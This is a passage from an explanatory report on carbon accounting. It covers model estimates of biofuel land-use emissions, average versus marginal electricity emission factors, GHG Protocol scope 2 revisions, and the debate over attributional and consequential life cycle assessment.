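(All figures use 30 years. The ranges cover 95 per cent of results, except that CARB's runs from its lowest run to its highest and Laborde and Valin's covers 90 per cent.)

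The ranges for Laborde and Valin and for the 2015 simulation do not overlap. Each range covers only the inputs that the analyst varied within the chosen model. EPA varied the carbon released per hectare but not the economic inputs, and Plevin and colleagues found that this misses most of the uncertainty. Fixing the carbon inputs for corn narrowed their range by only 10 per cent, while fixing the economic inputs narrowed it by 58 per cent. They also expected that changes to a model's structure could shift its average by tens of grams. For example, CARB used a version of GTAP that had new land-conversion elasticities and separated irrigated from rain-fed crops, among other changes. It estimated 11.8 grams for sugarcane ethanol, compared with 25.4 in the 2015 simulation.

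In slides for an EPA (2022) workshop, Plevin wrote that global economic and ecosystem models "are not truth machines". At the same workshop, EPA (2022) showed a chart of widely scattered estimates for corn ethanol and noted that estimates for soybean biodiesel vary just as much.

The estimates differ partly because analysts model different amounts of fuel in different years. After the workshop, EPA ran the same three scenarios through five models and published the comparison in June 2023, according to its page *Workshop on Biofuel Greenhouse Gas Modeling*. The scenarios were a reference case, one with more corn ethanol and one with more soybean biodiesel. Four of the models (ADAGE, GCAM, GLOBIOM and GTAP) simulate markets, and the fifth, GREET, is a supply-chain model from Argonne National Laboratory. Even with the same scenarios, the models' results for land differed.

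It also compared two types of model. CRC's *Transportation Fuel Life Cycle Assessment* (2019) classes GREET as attributional and EPA's own model for the Renewable Fuel Standard as consequential. Analysts can add a land-use change estimate to GREET's result, but they must take it from another model, usually GTAP-BIO.

Researchers have since used some of the models to study soybean biodiesel more closely. Escobar, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Uncertainty in Market-Mediated Responses to US Oilseed Biodiesel Demand*, tested GLOBIOM for 2020 to 2050, first by changing one input at a time and then with a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation is necessary because inputs can interact. For instance, a low yield response does more harm if the only land left to convert is forest.

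### Checking the models against observed land

Statistical studies of farmers' actual behavior offer a partial check on the models. *A review of domestic land use change attributable to U.S. biofuel policy* (Austin, Jones and Clark, 2022) compared 15 simulation studies with 14 empirical ones. The figures cover only land in the United States.

| Type of study | New cropland (million acres per billion gallons) |
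|---|---|
| All simulation models | 0.01 to 2.45 |
| General equilibrium models | 0.01 to 0.38 |
| Partial equilibrium models | 0.14 to 2.45 |
| National empirical studies | 0.38 to 0.66 |

All of the simulation studies found that biofuels increased cropland, and the empirical studies broadly agreed. The empirical estimates fall within the range of the simulations, but this is weak support for the models because the highest simulated estimate is 245 times the lowest. The highest general equilibrium estimate only equals the lowest empirical one, which is more informative. Austin and colleagues suggest that partial equilibrium models find more new cropland because they cover fewer markets and so give the economy fewer ways to adjust. General equilibrium models allow more adjustment and, judging by the empirical estimates, probably too much, at least within the United States. Their global totals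 could still be right if they overestimate clearing in other countries, but they could also underestimate it.

The effect of biofuels is hard to isolate in the empirical studies. Many compare land near ethanol plants with land further away, but a plant also raises corn prices for distant farmers, and this comparison can miss that effect. One study that measured both effects found that prices affected crop acreage three times as much as the plants did. It is even harder to separate the effect of the federal mandate from that of everything else that encouraged ethanol, such as high oil prices and state policies. Austin and colleagues' best estimate is that the mandate added between 1.1 and 7.0 million acres of cropland.

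The most contested empirical study is by Lark and colleagues, *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard* (2022). They estimated how much the mandate raised crop prices between 2008 and 2016, how farmers responded, and how much carbon the converted land lost, compared with a scenario in which ethanol production met only the smaller 2005 requirement. They found that emissions from American land alone were enough to cancel corn ethanol's advantage over gasoline. According to a US Department of Agriculture memorandum, *Review of Recent PNAS Publication on GHG Impacts of Corn Ethanol* (2022), replacing EPA's domestic figure with Lark's estimate moves corn ethanol's emissions from 21.4 per cent below gasoline's to at least 24.3 per cent above them.

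Researchers who work on GTAP-BIO and GREET published a rebuttal arguing, among other things, that corn yields had risen since 2007, so farmers needed less land for the same amount of ethanol. In their *Reply to Taheripour et al*, Lark's group answered that yields might have risen anyway. Only a rise caused by the mandate would count in its favour, and their price analysis had already allowed for any such rise. Some critics also doubt that the mandate caused all the growth in ethanol, and the group conceded that its results show the effect of greater demand for corn, whatever the source of that demand.

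The reply on yields is sound, because yield improvements that would have happened without the mandate cancel out of the comparison. The concession is more of a problem for anyone judging the mandate rather than the fuel, because some of the ethanol might have been made anyway.

Soybean biodiesel appears to need more land per gallon than corn ethanol. In *Land use effects of biofuel production in the US*, Wang and Khanna (2023) used a partial equilibrium model to compare actual conditions with scenarios that had no biofuel policy or only the corn ethanol mandate. They estimated that soybean biodiesel required between 0.78 and 1.5 million acres per billion gallons in 2018. Models of this type tend to give high estimates, so the comparison with the empirical figures for ethanol is rough.

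### Two opposite complaints

The fuel industry says the official estimates are too high and out of date. An ethanol trade group complained, in comments reported by Fuels Market News' *ACE to EPA*, that EPA still assigns corn ethanol 29 grams for land use, while recent versions of GREET give between 3.78 and 7.5. In work commissioned by the industry, the consultancy EH&E argues that estimates from the main models have been converging on values two to four times lower than those from older models.

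Part of the decline is justified, because early versions of GTAP-BIO paid little attention to farmers who plant two crops a year or return to idle fields. *The impact of considering land intensification and updated data* (2017) added these responses, and the estimated land needed for 1,000 gallons of corn ethanol fell from 0.13 hectares to 0.06. Searchinger's figures work out at about 0.73 hectares, twelve times the 2017 estimate. Farmers do use land more intensively when prices are high, and a model that ignores this will overstate the clearing.

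However, convergence between models is weaker evidence than it seems. GREET's low values come from GTAP-BIO, so the two are not independent evidence. Separate models can also agree by chance. California and EPA published similar land-use totals for corn ethanol around 2010, but they had modelled land use so differently that the Renewable Fuels Association's *Differences in CARB and EPA Lifecycle Modeling for Corn Ethanol* judged the similarity to be mostly a coincidence.

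Estimates have also fallen most for foreign land, which is the hardest to check. The same association's *Review of EPA's RFS2 Lifecycle Emissions Analysis for Corn Ethanol* notes that foreign land was the largest category of emissions in EPA's analysis. Lewandrowski and colleagues (2019) later found much lower emissions from corn ethanol overall. *A Critique of Lifecycle Emissions Modeling* (2019), from the environmental research group ICCT, attributes that result largely to a lower figure for foreign land, which works out at under 9 grams per megajoule, compared with EPA's 30.

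Several economists think the models may underestimate emissions from land-use change. If Berry is right about yields, the usual yield-price elasticity of 0.25 makes GTAP's results too low. Excluding unmanaged forest probably lowers them too. A more basic criticism is that modellers extrapolate from elasticities estimated for one crop in one region decades ago, and then report the result to a tenth of a gram. Plevin and colleagues think that such precision gives a misleading sense of confidence, and that the results should serve as illustrations.

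The industry's complaint and the economists' can both be partly right, because they concern different inputs. Including intensification in a model lowers its estimate, while assuming weak yield responses or allowing forest to be converted raises it. The empirical evidence supports a positive figure for American land and suggests that the lowest simulations are too low. It provides much less information about land abroad, where most of the carbon may be.

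### Writing an uncertain number into law

In 2009, biofuel producers argued that California should leave land-use change out of its fuel standard until better methods were available. CARB refused. It replied that leaving out these emissions would amount to assuming they were zero, which could let fuels about as polluting as gasoline pass as low-carbon. This is a good argument, since hardly any of the evidence supports a value of zero.

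It also applies to CARB's omissions. CARB says it has found no other indirect effect large enough to matter. But Plevin and colleagues cite several studies in which additional biofuel makes fuel cheaper, and the resulting rebound in petroleum use causes more emissions than land-use change. Leaving that out amounts to assuming that ethanol displaces gasoline one for one. CARB also postponed counting the emissions from changes in fertiliser use, livestock and rice.

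California adds its land-use value to a fuel's supply-chain emissions and regulates the sum. The supply-chain figure mostly measures the fuel's share of existing emissions, while the land-use value estimates a change in emissions, so the sum is neither the fuel's share nor a full estimate of its effect. It may still be good enough for a regulator who mainly wants to rank fuels. California adds nothing for land use to waste cooking oil, 29.1 grams to soybean oil and 71.4 grams to palm oil, and most of the models would probably rank waste oil first.

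The federal Renewable Fuel Standard requires more precise models, because a fuel either qualifies or doesn't. The law requires EPA to count significant indirect emissions, and corn ethanol from new facilities has to emit at least 20 per cent less than gasoline. In 2010, EPA estimated that it would emit 21.4 per cent less. The margin of 1.4 percentage points equals about 1.3 grams per megajoule, but EPA's range for emissions from land-use change abroad was 18 grams wide, so the analysis could not show whether corn ethanol met the threshold.

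Plevin and colleagues suggest that a regulator who needs one number should use the average of many simulations instead of a single run with the best guess for each input, because the average accounts for the long tail of high results. She could also add a safety margin if underestimating emissions would do more harm than overestimating them, and either rule would at least make her choice explicit.

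The European Union's fuel rules left indirect land-use emissions out of the calculation, as Plevin and colleagues noted in 2015. The EU instead limited the fuels themselves. In 2015 it capped the contribution of food and feed crops to its renewable transport targets, and in 2018 it decided to phase out support by 2030 for fuels whose crops expand heavily into carbon-rich land, which in practice mainly means palm oil. Such a limit requires evidence about where a crop is expanding, but not an estimate of the grams of emissions caused by each megajoule of fuel. Its disadvantage is that it treats all crops below the threshold alike, although diverting one vegetable oil to fuel can lead growers to produce more of another.

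In the United States, by contrast, Congress passed a law in July 2025 that bars indirect land-use emissions from the calculation of the clean fuel production credit for fuel made after 2025. The credit, known as 45Z after its section of the tax code, pays producers more the less their fuel emits. The Treasury's proposed rules of 2026 and the emissions rates of September 2026 have to follow that exclusion, so counting these emissions again would require another law, even if the evidence about land use improved.

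The exclusion can substantially increase a producer's credit. A producer who meets the law's wage and apprenticeship requirements can earn up to a dollar a gallon. The credit falls linearly as the fuel's emissions rise, reaching zero at about 47 grams per megajoule, so each additional gram costs the producer about 2 cents a gallon. For a fuel that qualifies either way, leaving out a land-use value of 3.78 grams, the lowest of the recent GREET values, adds about 8 cents a gallon. Leaving out CARB's 19.8 grams adds about 42 cents. The credit is now calculated with a land-use value of zero, an assumption CARB rejected in 2009, so a producer who makes fuel from waste gets no advantage for using no cropland.

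## Electricity: average and marginal emission factors

The emissions of a power grid are on record, whereas nobody can measure how much land farmers clear because of ethanol. In the United States, most fossil-fuel generating units of 25 megawatts or more report their hourly carbon dioxide emissions, and grid planners report how much electricity their areas use. Even so, analysts' estimates of how much an additional kilowatt-hour adds to those emissions differ by a factor of about two.

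### Three factors for one grid

An emission factor is the amount of carbon dioxide that an analyst counts for each kilowatt-hour. Gagnon and Cole (2022) define the three in common use in *Planning for the evolution of the electric grid*. The average factor is the grid's total emissions divided by the electricity people use. The short-run marginal factor is the change in emissions per additional kilowatt-hour when the set of power stations stays fixed. The long-run marginal factor also includes the effect of power stations that companies build or close because demand has changed.

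An invented grid shows how far apart the three can be.

| Source | Output (billion kWh a year) | Emissions (g CO2/kWh) | Emissions (million tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and hydropower | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Wind and solar | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Gas | 30 | 400 | 12 |
| Coal | 20 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | | 32 |

A factory on this grid replaces its gas-fired boiler with an electric one that uses 100 million kilowatt-hours a year. The grid's average emission factor is 32 million tonnes divided by 100 billion kilowatt-hours, or 320 grams per kilowatt-hour.

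In the short run, the reactors, dams, wind farms and solar farms already produce all they can, so the extra electricity has to come from coal or gas. If each supplies half of it, the short-run factor is (1,000 + 400)/2 = 700 grams.

But the boiler will run for decades, and power companies plan for demand that lasts. Suppose they respond by building wind farms that supply 60 per cent of the additional electricity and gas plants that supply the other 40 per cent. The long-run factor is then 0.4 × 400 = 160 grams.

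The old boiler emitted 23,000 tonnes a year.

| Factor | g CO2/kWh | Electric boiler (tonnes a year) | Change from the old boiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 320 | 32,000 | +9,000 |
| Short-run marginal | 700 | 70,000 | +47,000 |
| Long-run marginal | 160 | 16,000 | −7,000 |

The average factor is the attributional one, and the only one of the three at which all customers' shares sum to the grid's 32 million tonnes. The other two are both consequential, but they differ in how much time the grid has to adjust, so one counts against the new boiler and the other in its favour. An analyst who followed Weidema's advice to assume a long-term change would use the factor of 160.

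If the power companies don't anticipate the factory's demand, both marginal factors apply in turn. Gagnon and Cole suggest weighting each by the number of years it covers. With three years at 700 grams and seventeen at 160, the electric boiler causes 482,000 tonnes of emissions over twenty years, slightly more than the 460,000 from the old one. The choice between the boilers therefore depends on how quickly the power companies build new capacity.

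### American power stations in the 2010s

Holland, Kotchen and colleagues (2022), in *Why marginal CO2 emissions are not decreasing for US electricity*, estimated short-run factors from the hourly records for 2010 to 2019. They treated the three large American grids (East, West and Texas) separately and fitted this equation for each year:

emissions in hour t = β × load in hour t + α + error

Load is the electricity people use in that hour. The term α takes a separate value for each hour of the day in each month, so the regression compares, for example, 3 p.m. on a hot July day with 3 p.m. on a cooler July day. The coefficient β is how much more the power stations emitted for each additional kilowatt-hour people used. The method needs no assumptions about how power companies behave or which power lines are congested, because the recorded emissions already reflect both.

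Average emissions fell by 28 per cent over the decade, while marginal emissions rose by 7 per cent. The marginal factor rose by 6 per cent in the East and 15 per cent in the West, and showed no significant trend in Texas. By 2019 the national average was 0.86 pounds (about 390 grams) per kilowatt-hour, and the marginal factor was about 50 per cent higher, at close to 590 grams.

Average and marginal emission factors diverged because coal plants generated less electricity overall but responded more to changes in demand. Cheap shale gas and growing wind and solar power cut coal generation by 48 per cent. Coal plants had traditionally run steadily while gas plants followed demand. As gas took over more of the steady generation, coal plants had spare capacity and began to follow demand too. In the West, an additional kilowatt-hour of load raised coal generation by 0.11 kilowatt-hours in 2010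 and by 0.22 a decade later. Coal plants also burn more fuel per kilowatt-hour when they run well below capacity, but this explains little of the rise in marginal emissions.

Holland and colleagues then applied their estimates to the Biden administration's target that half of new vehicles sold in 2030 be electric. With just under 60 million electric vehicles on the road that year, carbon dioxide emissions from gasoline would fall by 171 to 235 million tonnes. Charging the vehicles would add 104 to 114 million tonnes at power stations, leaving a net reduction of 57 to 131 million tonnes. Using average factors would overestimate that reduction by 27 to 114 per cent.

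The regression provides strong evidence of how existing plants respond to a hot afternoon, but weaker evidence of how the power sector would respond to electric cars. It relies on hourly swings in demand, which are too brief to prompt companies to build power stations. Charging the cars would take additional electricity equal to about 4 per cent of what the country generated in 2019, and companies would have years to plan for that demand. Holland and colleagues say their result holds unless the power sector changes far more than it did in the 2010s.

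### Power stations that nobody has built yet

Gagnon and Cole, of the National Renewable Energy Laboratory in Colorado, estimated a long-run factor with ReEDS, a model that projects which plants American companies will build, close and run. They ran it once as a baseline and once with 5 per cent more load in every hour from 2024 onwards. The factor is the difference in emissions divided by the difference in load:

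long-run factor = Σ [(E₁ − E₀)/(1 + r)ᵗ] / Σ [(L₁ − L₀)/(1 + r)ᵗ]

E is emissions and L is load in year t, with the additional load (1) or without it (0). The sums cover 20 years, and the discount rate r, 3 per cent, gives later emissions less weight. Gagnon and Cole calculated this separately for different hours.

They then tested how well each factor predicts the effect of a new load. They added 31 loads to the model one at a time, some mostly at night, some mostly by day and some around the clock. For each load, they compared the emissions in the model with those implied by each factor. The table gives the typical error (the root-mean-square error) in grams per kilowatt-hour. In the first column, the average and short-run factors come from the 2024 grid, as is usual in practice. In the second, they come from the same 20-year projection as the long-run factor.

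| Factor | Error, 2024 grid | Error, 20-year projection |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run marginal | 131 | 131 |
| Average | 201 | 174 |
| Short-run marginal | 476 | 376 |

For a load that runs around the clock, the long-run factor was 392 grams and the short-run factor 756. The short-run factor calculated from the 2024 grid overestimated the emissions of all 31 loads, because it left out the wind and solar farms that companies would build to supply them. A forecast of the future grid reduced the error but did not remove it, since even a good forecast leaves out what the new load itself adds. The average factor was fairly accurate by luck, because two errors roughly cancelled. It counted nuclear and hydropower, which would not help to supply the new load, and it counted too little wind and solar.

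The factors also ranked the same actions differently. In the model, charging cars by day caused lower emissions than charging them at night, because daytime demand encourages companies to build solar farms. Nationally, the short-run factor hardly differed between day and night. The average factor was lower at night, when nuclear and hydropower supply more of the electricity, so a driver who followed it would have chosen the worse time. The long-run factor ranked the two times correctly but underestimated the difference.

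Both the factors and the emissions they were used to predict came from ReEDS. The test therefore shows that the long-run factor summarises the model better than the other two do, but not whether companies will build what the model projects. Gagnon and Cole warn that a long-run factor from a poor model could be worse than a short-run factor from real data. They also assumed that the grid adapts at once to a new load, which favours the long-run factor.

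Later publications have mostly argued for including new plants. In December 2022, Gagnon, Bistline and colleagues (2022) objected to the article by Holland and colleagues in a letter to the journal that had published it, titled *Short-run marginal emission rates omit important impacts of electric-sector interventions*. Gagnon, Cowiestoll and Schwarz (2023) published a new set of long-run factors for the United States as *Long-run Marginal Emission Rates for Electricity*. *Economy-wide evaluation of CO2 and air quality impacts of electrification*, which uses a different investment model, REGEN, finds that electrification lowers American emissions even without a national climate policy. It attributes the contrast with more pessimistic studies partly to their use of short-run factors.

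For a lasting change such as a fleet of cars, the case for counting new plants is convincing. Gagnon and Cole think long-run factors are probably appropriate in most of the United States for changes that last five years or more, though they know of no study of that threshold. Even a single evening's charging may call for the long-run factor if it is part of a habit that planners can see. The size of that factor is much less certain, partly because it depends on the future cost of solar panels.

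### Why nobody can observe a marginal factor

An analyst can calculate the average factor from measurements of electricity generation and chimney emissions. To observe a short-run marginal factor, she would need to see the same hour both with and without the additional load. The regression compares similar hours instead, so it estimates the typical response to additional load rather than the response to switching on a particular kettle.

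The software that many grid operators use to dispatch plants can show more directly which plant would respond next. But when power lines are congested, different plants respond in different places at the same moment. And if a battery supplies the extra kilowatt-hour, it has one less to supply later, so the emissions depend on which plant makes up for it then.

Calculating a long-run factor would require knowing how the grid would have developed over decades if demand had been different. Nobody can tell which customers' demand caused a company to build an existing wind farm, just as no Brazilian farmer knows how much of the soybean price is due to ethanol.

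### The rules for purchased electricity

Companies face this problem when they report the emissions from the electricity they buy, known as scope 2 emissions. Most follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, whose 2015 guidance requires two figures, both attributional. The location-based figure uses the average emission factor of the local grid. The market-based figure depends on contracts, so a company that buys certificates from a wind farm can count the electricity they cover as emission-free.

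The factory with the electric boiler would report 32,000 tonnes under the location-based method. If it bought certificates for 100 million kilowatt-hours of wind power, it would report zero under the market-based method. Customers' reports can still add up to the grid's total emissions if the other customers use the residual mix, which is the average for electricity that nobody has claimed. Once customers had claimed all 20 billion kilowatt-hours of wind and solar, the 32 million tonnes would be spread over the remaining 80 billion kilowatt-hours, at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. But if the wind farm would have run anyway, the certificates have only moved emissions from one customer's account to another's.

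The factory can also claim wind power from a stormy night for electricity it used on a calm afternoon, because companies may match certificates to consumption over a year. In October 2025, GHG Protocol proposed that large companies match certificates to consumption hour by hour, and that the electricity come from places that could plausibly deliver it to the buyer (*Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary*, 2026). Smaller companies would be exempt, existing long-term contracts could keep their status, and companies without hourly data could use standard load profiles.

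Suppose only 60 million of the factory's 100 million kilowatt-hours coincided with the wind farm's output. The factory would then have to use the residual mix for the other 40 million and would report 16,000 tonnes, assuming the same mix in every hour.

The consultation drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul* reports that only 22 per cent of all respondents, and 12 per cent of businesses, strongly favoured hourly matching. Reporting programmes and data providers were more supportive, while non-profit groups and academics were split. Companies, industry groups and consultants sent 62 per cent of the responses, so the totals mainly reflect the views of those who would have to do the work or advise on it.

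Many opponents argued that hourly matching would be expensive to administer and audit, and would discourage companies from buying clean power. Some also denied that it would make the accounts more accurate, saying that the market-based figure describes what a company buys, so it needs no physical link to what the company uses. Supporters replied that an inventory should reflect when and where a company uses electricity, and that stricter matching would direct money to new clean plants. Some wanted to go further and accept claims only from newer projects.

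Both camps wanted an attributional account to change investment. Hourly matching would make the factory's share more precise, but a company could comply by buying certificates from an old dam nearby, which would produce the same amount of power without the purchase. A rule that accepts only newer plants comes closer to capturing the effect of the purchase, although a new plant might also have been built without it. The opponents' prediction that companies would reduce their purchases of clean power matters only to the extent that those purchases lead to new plants, which an inventory doesn't measure.

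In July 2026 the organisation's standards board asked the technical working group to refine several market-based methods, which reflect different views of how company purchases lead to change. Trellis reported that the group would reconvene in September to look for a compromise. The Science Based Targets initiative has made hourly matching optional in its new corporate standard, at least for now.

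### A separate measure of avoided emissions

GHG Protocol consulted at the same time on a consequential measure, for companies that want to report what their electricity projects change. The method combines two rates. The operating margin is the emission rate of existing plants that run less because of a project, and the build margin is the rate of plants that companies would otherwise have built:

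avoided emissions = output × [(1 − w) × operating margin + w × build margin]

The weight w determines how much the build margin counts. On the invented grid, the operating margin is 700 grams per kilowatt-hour and the build margin is 160. A new wind farm that generates 100 million kilowatt-hours a year would avoid 70,000 tonnes a year if w were 0, 43,000 with the simple default of 0.5, and 16,000 if w were 1.

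GHG Protocol's *Consequential Electricity Sector Emissions Impacts* (2026) summarises 185 responses. Of the 133 respondents who gave a view on the proposed formula, 63 per cent considered it inappropriate. Many objected to the amount of hourly data it would require. Others called it one-sided because it would count the emissions that projects avoid but not those that a company's own consumption causes, which the working group's full proposal had included.

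The technical questions divided respondents along the same lines as the academic dispute. For the operating margin, 64 per cent of those who answered accepted statistical methods, which include the regression by Holland and colleagues, and 70 per cent accepted rates from grid operators' dispatch data. For the build margin, 70 per cent accepted a record of recently built plants. Only 44 per cent accepted models of future construction like the one Gagnon and Cole used, and a similar share of those who answered the opposite question rejected them. Respondents preferred recorded data because auditors can check it, but a list of recent plants can mislead when a grid is changing fast. A few respondents rejected the whole approach and denied that marginal power plants exist.

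If the wind farm would have been built without the company, its avoided emissions are zero, whatever weight or factor is used. Respondents most often wanted two tests of this to be compulsory. A project fails the regulatory test if the law already requires it, and it passes the timing test only if the buyer's contract comes before the developer's final decision to invest. Both are fairly easy to check, but neither proves that the contract caused the investment. A test of the project's finances would come closer, but it depends on confidential figures, and most respondents wanted it to be optional.

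ACORE (2026), an American renewable energy trade group, supports developing the measure, provided that it includes the emissions caused by consumption and is not used to justify hourly matching. The Emissions First Partnership, a coalition of 32 buyers, developers and non-profit groups, welcomed the work on "impact accounting" in a letter GHG Protocol published in 2026. Gavin McCormick of the non-profit WattTime told Trellis that the debate had overlooked cheap options that achieve more. For example, a company on a clean grid could pay for a wind farm on a coal-heavy one, where each kilowatt-hour displaces more carbon dioxide. The current market-based rules give no more credit for that than for a wind farm on a clean grid.

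Many respondents said that such a measure should accompany the inventory, not replace it. A utility, a buyer and a battery owner could each claim the same avoided emissions, and a company that subtracted them from its inventory would no longer be reporting its share of total emissions.

GHG Protocol has passed this work to a group on "actions and market instruments", which also covers goods such as steel and cement. As GHG Protocol describes it, the group's main proposal is that companies report in separate statements. The physical inventory would remain the foundation, a market-based inventory would cover contracts, and an impact statement would cover the effects of a company's actions. The proposal drew almost 500 responses, which GHG Protocol summarised on 23 September 2026. GHG Protocol expects to consult on a draft of its consolidated corporate standard in the second quarter of 2027.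 Its chief executive, Tim Mohin, would not give Trellis a timetable for the scope 2 revision, and companies still report under the 2015 guidance.

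## Which account should guide decisions and define responsibility

A company that followed the GHG Protocol's plan for separate statements would report both its share of emissions and the effects of its actions. LCA practitioners have argued since the 1990s about whether anyone needs both. Some hold that only a consequential result can support a decision, while others think an attributional result is often enough. They also disagree about whether a company is responsible for its share of a harm or for the difference it makes.

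### The exchange of 2014

In 1998 the LCA researcher Henrik Wenzel argued that the only purpose of an assessment is to inform decisions, so it must be consequential. Tillman replied two years later that an attributional study can show where a life cycle could be improved. She also doubted that analysts could reliably identify the processes a decision would change. Brander and colleagues trace this history and find much the same replies in the later debate.

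Plevin, Delucchi and Creutzig restarted the argument with their article on biofuels, whose full title ends with the words "misleads policy makers". Their main claim is that anyone choosing a policy needs to know the total change it would cause, which attributional studies do not try to estimate. However, they accepted that one proper use of such studies is to divide responsibility for environmental harm.

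In the longest reply, *On the uncanny capabilities of consequential LCA*, Suh and Yang (2014) agreed with Plevin and his co-authors on many points but thought the comparison unfair, because it set an ideal consequential study against attributional studies of average quality or worse. Showing that the ideal study would be better doesn't justify trusting the consequential studies that analysts actually produce. Suh and Yang also say that even general equilibrium models described as "dynamic" only compare one equilibrium with another.

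The research on electricity supports them to some extent. In Gagnon and Cole's test, the average factor, which is attributional, performed better than the crude short-run marginal factor. But it did so only by luck, and Gagnon and Cole had to model the consequences to find that out. An analyst can sometimes use a share to estimate a change, but needs separate evidence about the change to know when the estimate is usable.

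In *Response to "On the uncanny capabilities of consequential LCA"*, Plevin, Delucchi and Creutzig (2014) accused Suh and Yang of attacking a straw man. They said they had never credited consequential assessment with uncanny powers, and they quoted their own warnings that its results depend on uncertain inputs and on the choice of scenario. The quotations support their reply, but they do not help a policy-maker choose between a mediocre consequential study and a careful attributional one. Suh and Yang were right to raise that problem.

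Suh and Yang's objection to calling some models "wrong" is less convincing. They quote the economist Wassily Leontief, who wanted models to start from data and land on the ground again, and who complained that too many were "still flying". That is a good standard for any model, but a model can meet it for one purpose and fail it for another. In the earlier example, ethanol seemed to save 30 grams per megajoule but in fact added 6. Both fuels' footprints were correct, so better data on either life cycle would not have helped.

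### Studies that are neither one nor the other

Suh and Yang also denied that LCA divides neatly into two types. They argued that many studies fit neither type, and they tried to avoid both terms in their own publications. Yang later proposed a mixed method that uses an attributional study to find the stages that cause the most harm, then replaces some of the study's average data with marginal data. Brander and colleagues object that the result is no longer additive and does not estimate the whole change either.

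Studies that mix attributional and consequential methods can be useful, as California's fuel standard probably is for ranking fuels. But the fact that the methods can be mixed does not mean that the two kinds of assessment address the same question. Someone who uses a mixed study to choose a policy still wants to know what the policy would change, and the analyst has to explain how far the study falls short of showing that.

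Comparing two attributional studies can give the full change if they cover everything. Brander and colleagues suggest this for changes as large as a new technology. The analyst describes all the physical flows in the world with the technology and in the world without it, then subtracts. The result includes the "everything else" that a comparison of two footprints leaves out. A study of graphene as a replacement for indium tin oxide in electrodes claimed that comparing two attributional studies of future products is the same as a consequential study. Brander and colleagues accept this only for the physical flows in the products' own life cycles. A consequential study should also include changes that come through markets and, ideally, from producers learning to make the new material more cheaply.

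### Uncertain predictions

Dale and Kim (2014), in *Can the Predictions of Consequential Life Cycle Assessment Be Tested in the Real World?*, raised a different problem, which is that economic models may not accurately predict how a system will change. They had already tried to test predictions of indirect land-use change. A comment on that work, *Scientific analysis is essential to assess biofuel policy effects*, agrees that modellers must check their assumptions against empirical evidence. It adds that a model can estimate how much land farmers would convert under given assumptions, but cannot show that a biofuel policy caused any of the conversion.

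This is a good reason to distrust precise land-use figures, but not to go back to subtracting footprints. Choosing a policy that way also relies on predictions, including that ethanol leads no farmer to clear land. The empirical studies of American cropland count against that prediction.

Weidema calls the preference for attributional results on these grounds "the uncertainty argument" and regards it as an excuse for misusing them. Plevin and his co-authors reply that the uncertainty in consequential results reflects real ignorance about what a policy will do. They argue that policy-makers should know the extent of that ignorance and then prefer options that do well in every plausible scenario.

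The table compares how much each additional megajoule of the same ethanol and of a hypothetical waste-oil fuel changes emissions, if displacement is the only unknown. The ethanol has a footprint of 60 grams of CO2-equivalent per megajoule, compared with 20 for the waste-oil fuel and 90 for gasoline.

| Displacement rate | Ethanol (g CO2e) | Waste-oil fuel (g CO2e) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30 | −70 |
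| 0.6 | +6 | −34 |
| 1/3 | +30 | −10 |

Subtracting footprints gives only the top row, where both fuels cut emissions. A policy-maker who doesn't know which row is correct can still see that the waste-oil fuel cuts emissions in all three and ethanol in only one. But someone has to decide which scenarios are plausible, and that decision can change the result. At a displacement rate of 0.2, for example, the waste-oil fuel would also raise emissions, by 2 grams. The method also gives no answer when every option fails to cut emissions in some scenario, or when several options cut them in all scenarios.

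### Labels and compliance

Brandão, Clift and colleagues (2014), in *The Use of Life Cycle Assessment in the Support of Robust (Climate) Policy Making*, defended attributional assessment for product labels and for measuring whether companies comply with regulations. The journal also published a letter by Hertwich (2014), *Understanding the Climate Mitigation Benefits of Product Systems*. Plevin and colleagues answered all three letters in *Response to Comments on "Using Attributional Life Cycle Assessment"* (2014) and complained that many of the criticisms were outside the scope of their article. That is a fair answer on labels and compliance, since they had not argued against all uses of attributional studies. Dale and Kim's question is harder to dismiss, because it concerns the kind of prediction that Plevin and colleagues wanted policy-makers to use.

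Regulators have a strong case for writing shares into a rule to measure compliance. A fuel company can document how much gas its plant burned, and an inspector can check the records, but neither can trace a cleared field in Brazil to the plant. The choice of rule still has consequences, however, and accurate company figures do not justify a rule that rewards fuels that raise total emissions.

Labels are more difficult, because shoppers use them to choose between products. Weidema, Simas and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance of attributional and consequential information for environmental product labelling*, report general agreement in the literature that labels should be consequential, although every scheme in use is attributional. That agreement cannot be complete, given what Brandão and colleagues wrote. Weidema, Simas and colleagues developed a dual label showing both results for a product.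 For a carton of milk under the old European quotas, it would have shown one figure that included the farm and another that left it out, and shoppers would have needed some explanation to understand the difference.

### Responsibility for consequences

In 2018 Weidema and colleagues moved the argument from decisions to responsibility. They distinguish three views of what a company is responsible for: its supply chain, its value chain, or the consequences of its own decisions. Each view has a matching way of setting an assessment's boundaries, and they say none is right or wrong in general.

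Weidema and colleagues nevertheless argue that all three views ultimately depend on consequences. A company takes responsibility for a chain to address the concerns of the people it affects, who care about what happens to them. But a supply chain or value chain may include activities that the company cannot influence. They think it inconsistent for a company to answer for what others in the chain do while ignoring the effects of its own actions. They conclude that a responsible company must take responsibility for the consequential life cycle, and may add the rest of its chain.

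This view is very demanding for a company. The effects of doing nothing count, and the best action is whichever one achieves the most environmental improvement for the money, even if it has no connection to the company's products. A bakery might do more good by paying to seal a methane leak at a distant gas field than by changing its ovens.

One of the two reasons Brander and colleagues give why a consequential account isn't enough is that consequences do not add up to total emissions, as in the market where footprints summed to 450 kilograms and actual emissions were 315. A company that knows only what its decisions change cannot tell whether it has stayed within its share of a carbon budget.

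Brander and colleagues' other reason is that a consequential account needs a decision to assess, and a company could make an enormous number of decisions. This problem would remain even if the bakery could predict the effects of any one decision perfectly, because it still would not know which of ten thousand to examine. If it could have sealed the leak but never thought to, it is still responsible on this view for the methane that escaped. Brander and colleagues cite the philosopher Bernard Williams, who pointed out that under consequentialism people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do.

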